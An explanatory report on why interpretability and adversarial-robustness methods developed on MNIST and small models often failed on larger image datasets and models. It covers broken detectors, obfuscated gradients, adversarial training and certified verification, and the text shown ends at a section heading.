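# Interpretability and robustness methods that failed to transfer from small or toy settings

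## What counts as a failure to transfer from a small setting?

Interpretability methods aim to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Robustness methods aim to keep those outputs correct when someone tampers with the inputs. Researchers usually develop both in toy settings, where a small dataset, a small model or synthetic data stands in for the system they care about. Some methods that looked sound in these settings gave poor results on larger models or more realistic data. Closer testing showed that a few had never worked on the small problem either.

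### Networks, neurons and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier turns the brightness of every pixel into a score for each possible label, and a language model turns numbers that represent pieces of text into a score for each possible next piece. The operations are grouped into layers, and each layer takes in numbers that earlier layers produced.

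The units inside a layer are neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. Researchers also use "activation" for the list of these numbers across a layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model can have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. Training starts with random parameter values, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts them to make the correct answer slightly more likely.

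Anyone who has the trained network can print every parameter and record every activation, but doing so explains very little. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a post by interpretability researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, says that they know the mathematics of the trained network exactly but still do not know why it produces the behavior they observe.

To explain a network's activations, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in an image or the fact that a text is in French. A feature might correspond to one neuron or to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in the layer. If **a** is the layer's list of activations and **d** is a direction of length one, the strength of the feature is the dot product **a** · **d**. A single neuron is the special case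 in which **d** points along one axis. The difference matters because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

### What the methods are supposed to deliver

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. A researcher understands it when knowing its mechanisms lets her predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling it more precisely. The paper divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for the first step, a second network trained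 to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A saliency map has a narrower purpose. It aims to explain why the network gave one output rather than another for a single image, by scoring each pixel's supposed importance to that output.

No one has a list of a large language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so a wrong explanation can look as convincing as a right one.

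Robustness has a clearer target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to the original, by some measure of distance, while changing the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The distance has a cap, the perturbation budget, written ε. An attacker who starts from image x may use any image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and a common choice for photographs lets every pixel value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that budget. Researchers can rarely compute this number for a large network. They run the attacks they have and report the accuracy that survives, which can overstate the true figure and can never understate it. Some defenses do come with a mathematical guarantee for a bounded change, but most mitigations,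 as NIST observes, are empirical: people adopt them because they appear to work.

### The ladder of test settings

The simplest setting for images is MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it for trying out techniques on real data with little preparation. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid, or 784 numbers, with the digit centred on an empty background. The original scans were black and white, and grey levels appear only because resizing smoothed the edges of the digits. The task is now easy. LeCun and his coauthors list error rates from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks.

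CIFAR-10 is one step up, with 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has 3,072 numbers. An early baseline network got 18% of the test images wrong, or 11% when it also trained on altered copies of the images. ImageNet is a further step up. Its most used subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. AlexNet, which became known for its ImageNet results in 2012, had 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters.

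These steps change much more than size. A CIFAR-10 image holds only about four times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, but it also adds color, texture, cluttered backgrounds and varied poses. If a method works on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10, we cannot tell from that comparison alone which of these differences is responsible.

Language models also vary widely in size. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that alternate ordinary layers of neurons with attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The smallest transformers have a single layer, and Anthropic researchers extracted features from one in 2023 (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). The usual next size up is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The Pythia models, a research family released with snapshots from throughout training, include versions with as few as 14 million parameters. *Interpretability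 Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 larger models, from 1 billion parameters in 16 layers to 72 billion in 80 layers. Some models are larger still, but companies routinely keep the parameter counts of their proprietary models secret, so outside researchers often cannot say how much larger commercial systems are than the models in their own experiments.

Synthetic data is a separate kind of small setting. A researcher writes a program that chooses some features, mixes them together and outputs artificial activations. Because she put the true features there herself, she can count how many of them a method recovers, which she can't do in a real network, where the true features are unknown.

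The other reasons for starting small are money and time. Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*), so nobody trains one ten times to try ten variations. Interpretation is expensive too. A sparse dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and a full analysis needs one for every layer. By contrast, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used a 2022 Mac laptop to run nine separately trained copies of each of four small Pythia models at 16 points in their training.

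Starting small is often good science. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

### What it means to transfer

In this report, a method or finding transfers if it still holds in a larger or more realistic setting. A method transfers if the same recipe still works when researchers apply it to the new network. For example, a defense still stops attacks, or a dictionary still contains usable features. A finding, which is a claim about what goes on inside a network, transfers if it is also true of the new network.

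Transfer comes in degrees. Armstrong and colleagues, who carry a tool built inside one model over to another, measure it as the share of the target model's own effect:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E₀ is the result with no tool, E_native is the result with a tool built inside the target model, and E_carried is the result with the imported tool. A value of 1 means that the imported tool works as well as the native one, and a value of 0 means that it does nothing. Many reports of success in a small setting give a score without either of the results that define 0 and 1, so it is hard to say later how much of the success was lost.

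Findings are harder to score, because two networks can share a mechanism in one respect and differ in another. Trott lists five such respects: what a component does, where it sits in the network, when it appears in training, which other components it works with, and what region of weight or activation space it occupies. In the Pythia models, attention heads that attend to the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) appeared at about the same point in training across all four sizes, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Whether that finding transferred depends on whether the claim is about timing or position.

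König and colleagues treat this as a question of external validity, a term from the social sciences for whether a result in one setting applies to the setting of interest. They add that experiments on small models alone cannot establish external validity, which requires running the large experiment at least once.

### Why a result might fail to carry over

A method that appears to stop working on a larger system may have failed for at least three reasons other than size, the obvious one, or it may not have failed at all.

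A method may succeed in a small setting because of a peculiar property of that setting. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a defense can erase a small perturbation by rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme, but the same rounding ruins a color photograph. Testing the method on a second small dataset without the property is enough to expose this, so a large model isn't needed.

The test may also have been too weak at any size. If a system fails on one random draw in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). An attacker would search for that failure deliberately, so a serious evaluation needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that many evaluations still lack this kind of rigor, and that even robustness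 to small perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved. The equivalent check in interpretability is a randomized baseline, in which researchers replace the learned parts of the method or the network with random values and rerun everything. If the score barely drops, it was poor evidence that the method had found anything the network learned.

Strictly speaking, a method that passed only a weak test has not failed to transfer, because there was never a sound result to carry over. König and colleagues would class this as a problem of construct validity. The quantity the researchers measured, such as accuracy under one weak attack, was not the one they meant to measure. Testing at scale is the remedy when a sound experiment was simply too small, but repeating a weak test on a bigger dataset may well produce the same false reassurance.

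Results on synthetic data can fail to transfer because the data rests on a wrong assumption. An SAE may recover every feature from artificial activations in which each feature is rare and occupies a single direction, but Sharkey and colleagues report that some features in real models do not fit in one dimension. Researchers can check for this problem by changing the generating program's assumptions one at a time and seeing when the method fails.

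Sometimes the mechanism changes with size. In a mild example, Trott's look-back heads appeared somewhat earlier in the larger Pythia models and reached higher peaks. A more serious example is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were missing. It is accurate for simple models such as linear regression, but König and colleagues explain that its assumptions don't hold in frontier models, whose training is far more irregular. Some behaviors don't exist below a certain size, so they can't be studied in small models. The best evidence that size causes a difference comes from a series of models that differ in little else. König and colleagues note that predictions from small models often fail when the training data or other parts of the training recipe change along with the scale.

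Finally, a method may be wrongly judged to have failed, so negative results need to be tested as well as positive ones. Researchers largely gave up on explaining models through single neurons and turned to learned dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as SAEs do.

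More than one of these explanations can apply to a single case, and separating them usually takes more than one follow-up experiment. Well-documented cases can show how transfer fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. They are well documented because a method was popular enough for someone to rerun it and the result was interesting enough to publish. Methods that transferred without trouble get less attention, as do methods that nobody retried. Estimating a failure rate requires a sample that represents the population, and Trott finds no clear principle yet for what a representative sample of language models would be.

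## Why did defenses that worked on MNIST fail on larger image datasets?

Defenses against adversarial examples are among the best-documented failures to transfer, because it is easy to check whether an attack fools the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the published detection methods they tested. Several of these methods had made attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits harder, and two required changes large enough that the digits began to look odd to a person. On CIFAR-10's small color photographs, none of the methods forced the attacker to make a visible change.

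### Measuring a small change

Whether an altered image x′ counts as close to the original x depends on how the distance between them is defined. Let δ = x′ − x be the list of changes to the pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Three distances are common:

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L0: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of pixels with δᵢ ≠ 0

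The L-infinity and L2 distances can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite order. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3, the L-infinity distance is 0.3 and the L2 distance is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, both distances are 1.

Carlini and Wagner's attack searched for the image closest to the original that fooled the defense, without a fixed budget ε for any of these distances. They reported the mean L2 distance between these images and their originals, called the distortion. A better defense gives a larger distortion.

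### Ten detectors on digits and photographs

A detector doesn't try to label an adversarial image correctly. It only has to flag the image so that the system can reject it. To test one, Carlini and Wagner minimized

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ(x′) is large until the network prefers the attacker's label, and the constant c balances a small change against a successful one. They ran this attack in ignorance of the detector, then with full knowledge of it, and in some cases with knowledge of the method but not of the trained parameters.

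Even without a defense, MNIST networks were harder to attack than CIFAR-10 networks. Fooling an undefended MNIST network took a mean distortion of 2.05. Fooling an undefended CIFAR-10 network took only 0.169 in one experiment, although CIFAR-10 images contain four times as many pixel values.

Kernel density estimation, a detector by Feinman and colleagues, held up best on MNIST. It rests on the idea that an adversarial image may receive the label "7" while its activations look unlike those of real sevens. The detector first records the activations h(x) of the network's last hidden layer. If the network labels the image t, the detector compares h(x) with the activations of every training image s in the set X_t of images with that label, and averages the similarities:

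KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

(Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which a Gaussian kernel needs.) Each term is 1 when the two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by σ. The detector flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

With σ = 1 and only three training sevens, a genuine seven at squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from them scores (0.90 + 0.82 + 0.74)/3 = 0.82. An altered "1" that the network misclassifies as a seven, at squared distances of 2, 3 and 4, scores about 0.07. Any threshold between the two scores detects the altered image.

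On MNIST, this defense caught attacks by people who didn't know about it. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their attack formula that disappears only when the image scores higher than the median training image. They first found an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusted it until it passed. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing something wrong with the digits.

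On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless even against an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner compared each test photograph with its closest adversarial version, and the adversarial one scored as more natural 80% of the time, so no threshold on the score could make the detector work. They suspect that the method works on MNIST because it amounts to comparing an image with its nearest neighbors, and earlier work found that a very similar classifier resists attacks on digits.

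A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel failed because it relied on a difference between clean and adversarial images that appeared in MNIST but not in CIFAR-10. It used principal component analysis, which redescribes images along new axes, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Adversarial digits had unusual weight on the last axes, which looked like a general sign of tampering. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels of MNIST images, which are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 axes, which carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, mostly describe those pixels, and typical attacks change them slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, so the difference disappeared. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the later axes unchanged.

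One detector went against the pattern by working better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Feinman and colleagues also proposed running the network many times, with a random selection of neurons switched off each time, and flagging images on which the predictions disagreed. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, this caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. An informed attacker still beat it 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 had to make changes about five times as large. Those changes, with a distortion of 1.1, were still invisible to people. MNIST results can therefore understate how well a defense works, though in this group they overstated it much more often.

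Carlini and Wagner found that defenses whose authors had tested them only on MNIST typically had one of three faults:

- The method could not produce an accurate classifier for CIFAR-10 at all.
- It was useless on CIFAR-10, where it missed even the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that its inventors had not designed to be strong.
- It was even weaker against attack on CIFAR-10 than the other defenses.

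The first fault was that defenses were tested only on MNIST, which a researcher could have noticed without running an attack. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing on several datasets. They thought CIFAR-10 was a reasonable choice, with ImageNet to follow as defenses improved.

### Why rounding protects a digit

The nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST help even defenses that never look at the margins. In an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues counted pixel values. In an average MNIST image more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before the network receives the image, and an attacker may move each pixel by at most 0.3:

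| Original pixel | Rounded | After the attack | Rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | change erased |
| 1.00 (middle of a stroke) | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | change erased |
| 0.15 (faint edge) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | change erased |
| 0.40 (edge) | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | change gets through |
| 0.65 (edge) | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | change gets through |

Only a pixel that starts between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the midpoint. The attacker may change all 784 pixels, but on average only about 47 of those changes can have any effect, mostly at the edges of strokes.

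Tramèr and colleagues applied this rounding to the inputs of a network trained without adversarial examples. Under an iterative attack with full access to the model, the network's error was at most 11.4%, close to that of the best defense at the time.

That figure may overstate the network's robustness. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran a wider set of attacks on a similar network that was trained and tested on rounded images. It kept 64% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, while an undefended network kept 0%, so rounding still accounts for a great deal of the robustness.

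On photographs, the same rounding discards information the network needs to tell a cat from a dog. Rounding each of the three color values to 0 or 255 leaves only eight colors, so a pale blue sky can merge with the cloud in front of it. If brightness values are spread evenly over the scale, an attacker with the usual budget of 8 steps out of 255 can still flip only about 6% of them, much as on MNIST, because only the 16 values from 120 to 135 can cross the midpoint.

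A defender could keep more of the picture by rounding pixel values to 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart. But an attacker who can change a value by up to 8 steps could then push 16 values across each of the 15 boundaries between levels, or 240 of the 256 possible values. Rounding would amplify the attack by turning each of these changes into a jump of 17 steps. This tradeoff doesn't arise on MNIST because its images need only two levels and most pixels are already at one of them. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no comparably simple way to clean up ImageNet images.

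### Adversarial training

The strongest defense of 2017 used no detector and no explicit rounding. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attacker has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label of image x, and E is the average over the data. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The inner part finds the change within the budget that most increases the loss for the current parameters. The outer part finds parameters that keep the loss low under such changes. If the worst loss is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network.

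Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Their attack starts from a random point within the budget and calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has moved too far back to within ε of its original value, and repeats. An ordinary training step then updates the network on the altered image with its correct label.

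The MNIST network was trained against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, using 40 steps of 0.01. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the hardest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 8/255 per pixel, or about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the MNIST limit. The network trained there classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with normal training scored 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under attack.

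Adversarial training therefore improved robustness on photographs, but it gave less protection than it had on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

Madry and colleagues also showed that robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. When they trained their CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks, it reached 95.1% accuracy against one-step attacks but 0.0% against PGD, a multi-step attack. Earlier work on ImageNet had trained on one-step attacks to save computing time. Tramèr and colleagues found that those networks learned to make the one-step attack less effective, but remained vulnerable to stronger attacks.

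What had the MNIST network learned? Mądry and colleagues looked inside and reported the answer in an appendix. The first layer had 32 filters, small patterns of weights that slide across the image. The trained network used three of them, and each had a single nonzero weight. With one weight α and a constant β, a filter computes

max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel x. Its output is zero until the pixel passes β/α. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, an attacker can lift a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 and the filter still outputs 0. Training had found its own version of rounding, with no instruction to do so. This fits the explanation by Tramèr and colleagues that the near-binary pixels of MNIST made robustness unusually easy there.

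Thresholding filters can't be the whole explanation. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, and PGD fooled it on every test image. One likely reason is that such a filter removes the attacker's changes only from dark pixels. Above the threshold, it passes the change along, multiplied by α, whereas true rounding removes changes from both dark and bright pixels.

The learned thresholds suited one distance and one budget. Schott and colleagues took the trained MNIST network that Mądry's group had released and attacked it under all three distances. The table gives the percentage of digits that each network still classified correctly after the best of their attacks:

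| Network | No attack | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Rounded inputs | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Schott and colleagues, rounded inputs | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network is easier to fool than an undefended one when an attacker can change a few pixels by any amount. Changing four or fewer pixels was enough to make it misclassify half the digits, compared with nine or fewer for the undefended network. Turning a black pixel fully white takes it well past a threshold of 0.4.

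The L2 result had looked much better in the original paper, where the typical successful attack needed a distance above 5. Schott and colleagues reduced the median to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack. This attack uses only the network's final decisions, so it is unaffected by obfuscated gradients, a defect that leaves gradient-based attacks with no useful gradients to follow. Tramèr and colleagues simply rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running an L-infinity attack, and accuracy fell to 65% for both the adversarially trained network and the one with rounded inputs. Without the attack, the error on rotated digits was under 5%.

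The network that Schott and colleagues proposed instead also transferred poorly from MNIST. It learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best reproduces the image. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it labelled only 54% of photographs correctly, even without an attack. This is the first fault on the list that Carlini and Wagner had published a year earlier.

### Robust accuracy now and what it costs

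Researchers now compare image defenses mainly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It has tracks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyzed all 186 defended models on the leaderboard in July 2026.

Defenses work far better on photographs than they did in 2017. That year, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best network now keeps 75.28% at the same budget under a stronger test, although it still misclassifies a quarter of the images after changes that are usually hard to see. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is half as large (4/255), *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* set a record of 38.61% in 2022, and the leading model now reaches 62.12%. Progress on the leaderboard has stalled,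 however, since its newest model dates from 2024.

Both leaders use a post-training step from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that suppresses small variations of a network's activations around their average. It raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack only slightly, from 76.36% to 78.21% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 61.42% to 61.78% for the ImageNet network. Nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial training.

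Defended networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the leading defended network classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Part of the gap is due to the undefended networks' better architectures, so Bunzel also compared each ImageNet defense with an undefended network of the same or nearly the same design. The defended networks were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

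Even partial protection for images 32 pixels wide also takes a lot of data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the kind of network that the CIFAR-10 leader builds on. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the network's training mixed these with 300 million from an image generator, for 500 million training samples in all. The usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as a normal one. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in total, which by the paper's rule of thumb is roughly a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters.

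More of everything would help, slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants they estimated from the training runs, and better artificial images lower both B and E. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which limits accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 90%. Reaching that limit would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their own record required, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the 2024 generation.

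*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews research in which larger models were generally more robust on ImageNet too. It also cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust, so the trend in image classifiers is a poor guide to other systems.

The predicted ceiling can be partly explained by attacked images that people can't label correctly either. Three members of Bartoldson's team, along with the language model GPT-4, labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the record network. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made the image look convincingly like something else. If people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, the same as the predicted ceiling. The panel was small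 and not very independent, since its three human raters came from the team that built the network. Still, if an attack turns a horse into a picture of another animal, the correct label has changed, and the network shouldn't be marked wrong for giving the new one. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

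## Were the failed defenses robust on any dataset, or only weakly tested?

Some of the defenses that failed on photographs may never have been robust on digits either, if their inventors tested them only with weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but no proof. The researchers attacked six of the defenses on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and only one on MNIST, so small data can't explain most of the results.

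Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the defect that leaves gradient-based attacks with nothing useful to follow. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets that the inventors had set. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of them:

| Defense | What it does to the image | Dataset | Inventors' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
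| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards ones that a generative model rates as likely | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and border at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

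### Why a broken gradient looks like robustness

The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attack such as PGD follows the gradient to find a harmful change. If the gradient is zero or wrong, the attack fails even when a harmful change exists.

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.68 into 1111110000, with a one for each of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on that the value exceeds. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope of the network's output is zero. Raising it to 0.71 crosses a threshold and gives 1111111000, which may be enough to change the label. That larger step is within the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, but the zero slope at 0.68 gives an attack that relies on it no direction in which to move the pixel.

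Randomness can also interfere with an attack, because the gradient for one random resizing of an image may be wrong for the next. In defenses that run a network many times in sequence, the gradient can become too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues got around these problems by estimating a usable gradient. For thermometer encoding, they used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced its steps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. For random defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

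A researcher can often detect the problem without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
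- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The original published results for thermometer encoding included one of these signs. Combined with adversarial training, the method kept 80% accuracy against its inventors' own full-access attack but only 67% against images designed to fool a different network. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

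The inventors of random resizing considered a stronger attack that would cover more of the possible resizings, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack that averaged over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero. They argue that evaluators shouldn't artificially limit an attacker's computing power, because a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

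Adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not show that it was less robust than its inventors claimed.

Defense-GAN, the defense that Athalye and colleagues only partly defeated, was also the only one they tested on MNIST. It uses a generative model to redraw each digit before classifying it, and it kept 55% accuracy under attack. This is weak evidence that using a simple digit dataset made the defense more robust. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the images the generator can draw, and a perfect redrawing step would leave those unchanged. The actual step is imperfect, and its errors happen to spoil some attacks.

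### True risk and measured risk

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the error in such tests a definition. The true adversarial risk, L(θ), is the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimize. An evaluation measures only the average loss ℓ on the images that one particular attack f produces:

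L̂(θ, f) = E [ ℓ(θ, f(x), y) ]

The difference, L(θ) − L̂(θ, f), is the network's obscurity to that attack. Researchers can prove that the obscurity is large by finding a stronger attack, but no attack can prove that it is zero.

On ImageNet, Uesato and colleagues found their biggest gap between a defense's accuracy under weak and strong attacks. The defense was the high-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans up images before classification. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers didn't know which defense they faced. In a replication of its inventors' hardest test, which used images designed to fool the classifier without the denoiser, it kept 75% accuracy with a perturbation budget of 2/255. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

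They also checked whether adversarial training had made the network's weaknesses harder for PGD to find. Their alternative attack makes small random changes to the image and measures the resulting loss, so it needs no gradient. The adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy against this attack, compared with 47% against PGD. On only 0.2% of images, the new attack succeeded and PGD failed.

Even with a strong attack, an average over a test set can hide the most fragile images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that a small change seemed likely to push into another class. After adversarial training, they tried to restore the correct labels on the images whose wrong labels the network had learned, using changes of at most 8/255. They succeeded on 91.1%, while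 an ordinary attack fooled the network on 36.8% of the images it had classified correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The network had also trained on thousands of correctly labelled images of the same kind, which probably made the correct labels easy to restore. The result is better evidence that fragile cases exist than that published averages are wrong.

### Proofs that did not scale

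Formal verification proves that no change within the budget alters a network's label for an image, so its results do not depend on attacks. Early proofs were sound, but computing them for large networks was too hard.

Exact verification is hard because a small change to the image can switch some neurons between outputting zero and passing on their total. If n neurons can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, or about a billion for 30 neurons. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had reached networks with about 100,000 activations, and only when training had restricted what the networks could learn.

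Interval bound propagation is much faster because it tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. The computed range always contains the true values, but it can be wider than necessary. Suppose a pixel x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, two neurons both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width grows from layer to layer until the ranges are too wide to rule out a wrong label.

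Robustness can be hard to certify even on small images. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on MNIST that kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.1. A modern verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The same happened with their networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

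Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to verify, usually by including the interval bounds in the training loss. This lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 73.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the verifiable one classified 53.7% correctly. Melis and colleagues could prove the verifiable network robust on 35.8% of the test images. The highest figure in their comparison was 40.4%, from a specialized architecture. Scaling these methods remains a problem, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares recent progress on small images, from CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 pixels.

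### What randomized smoothing changed

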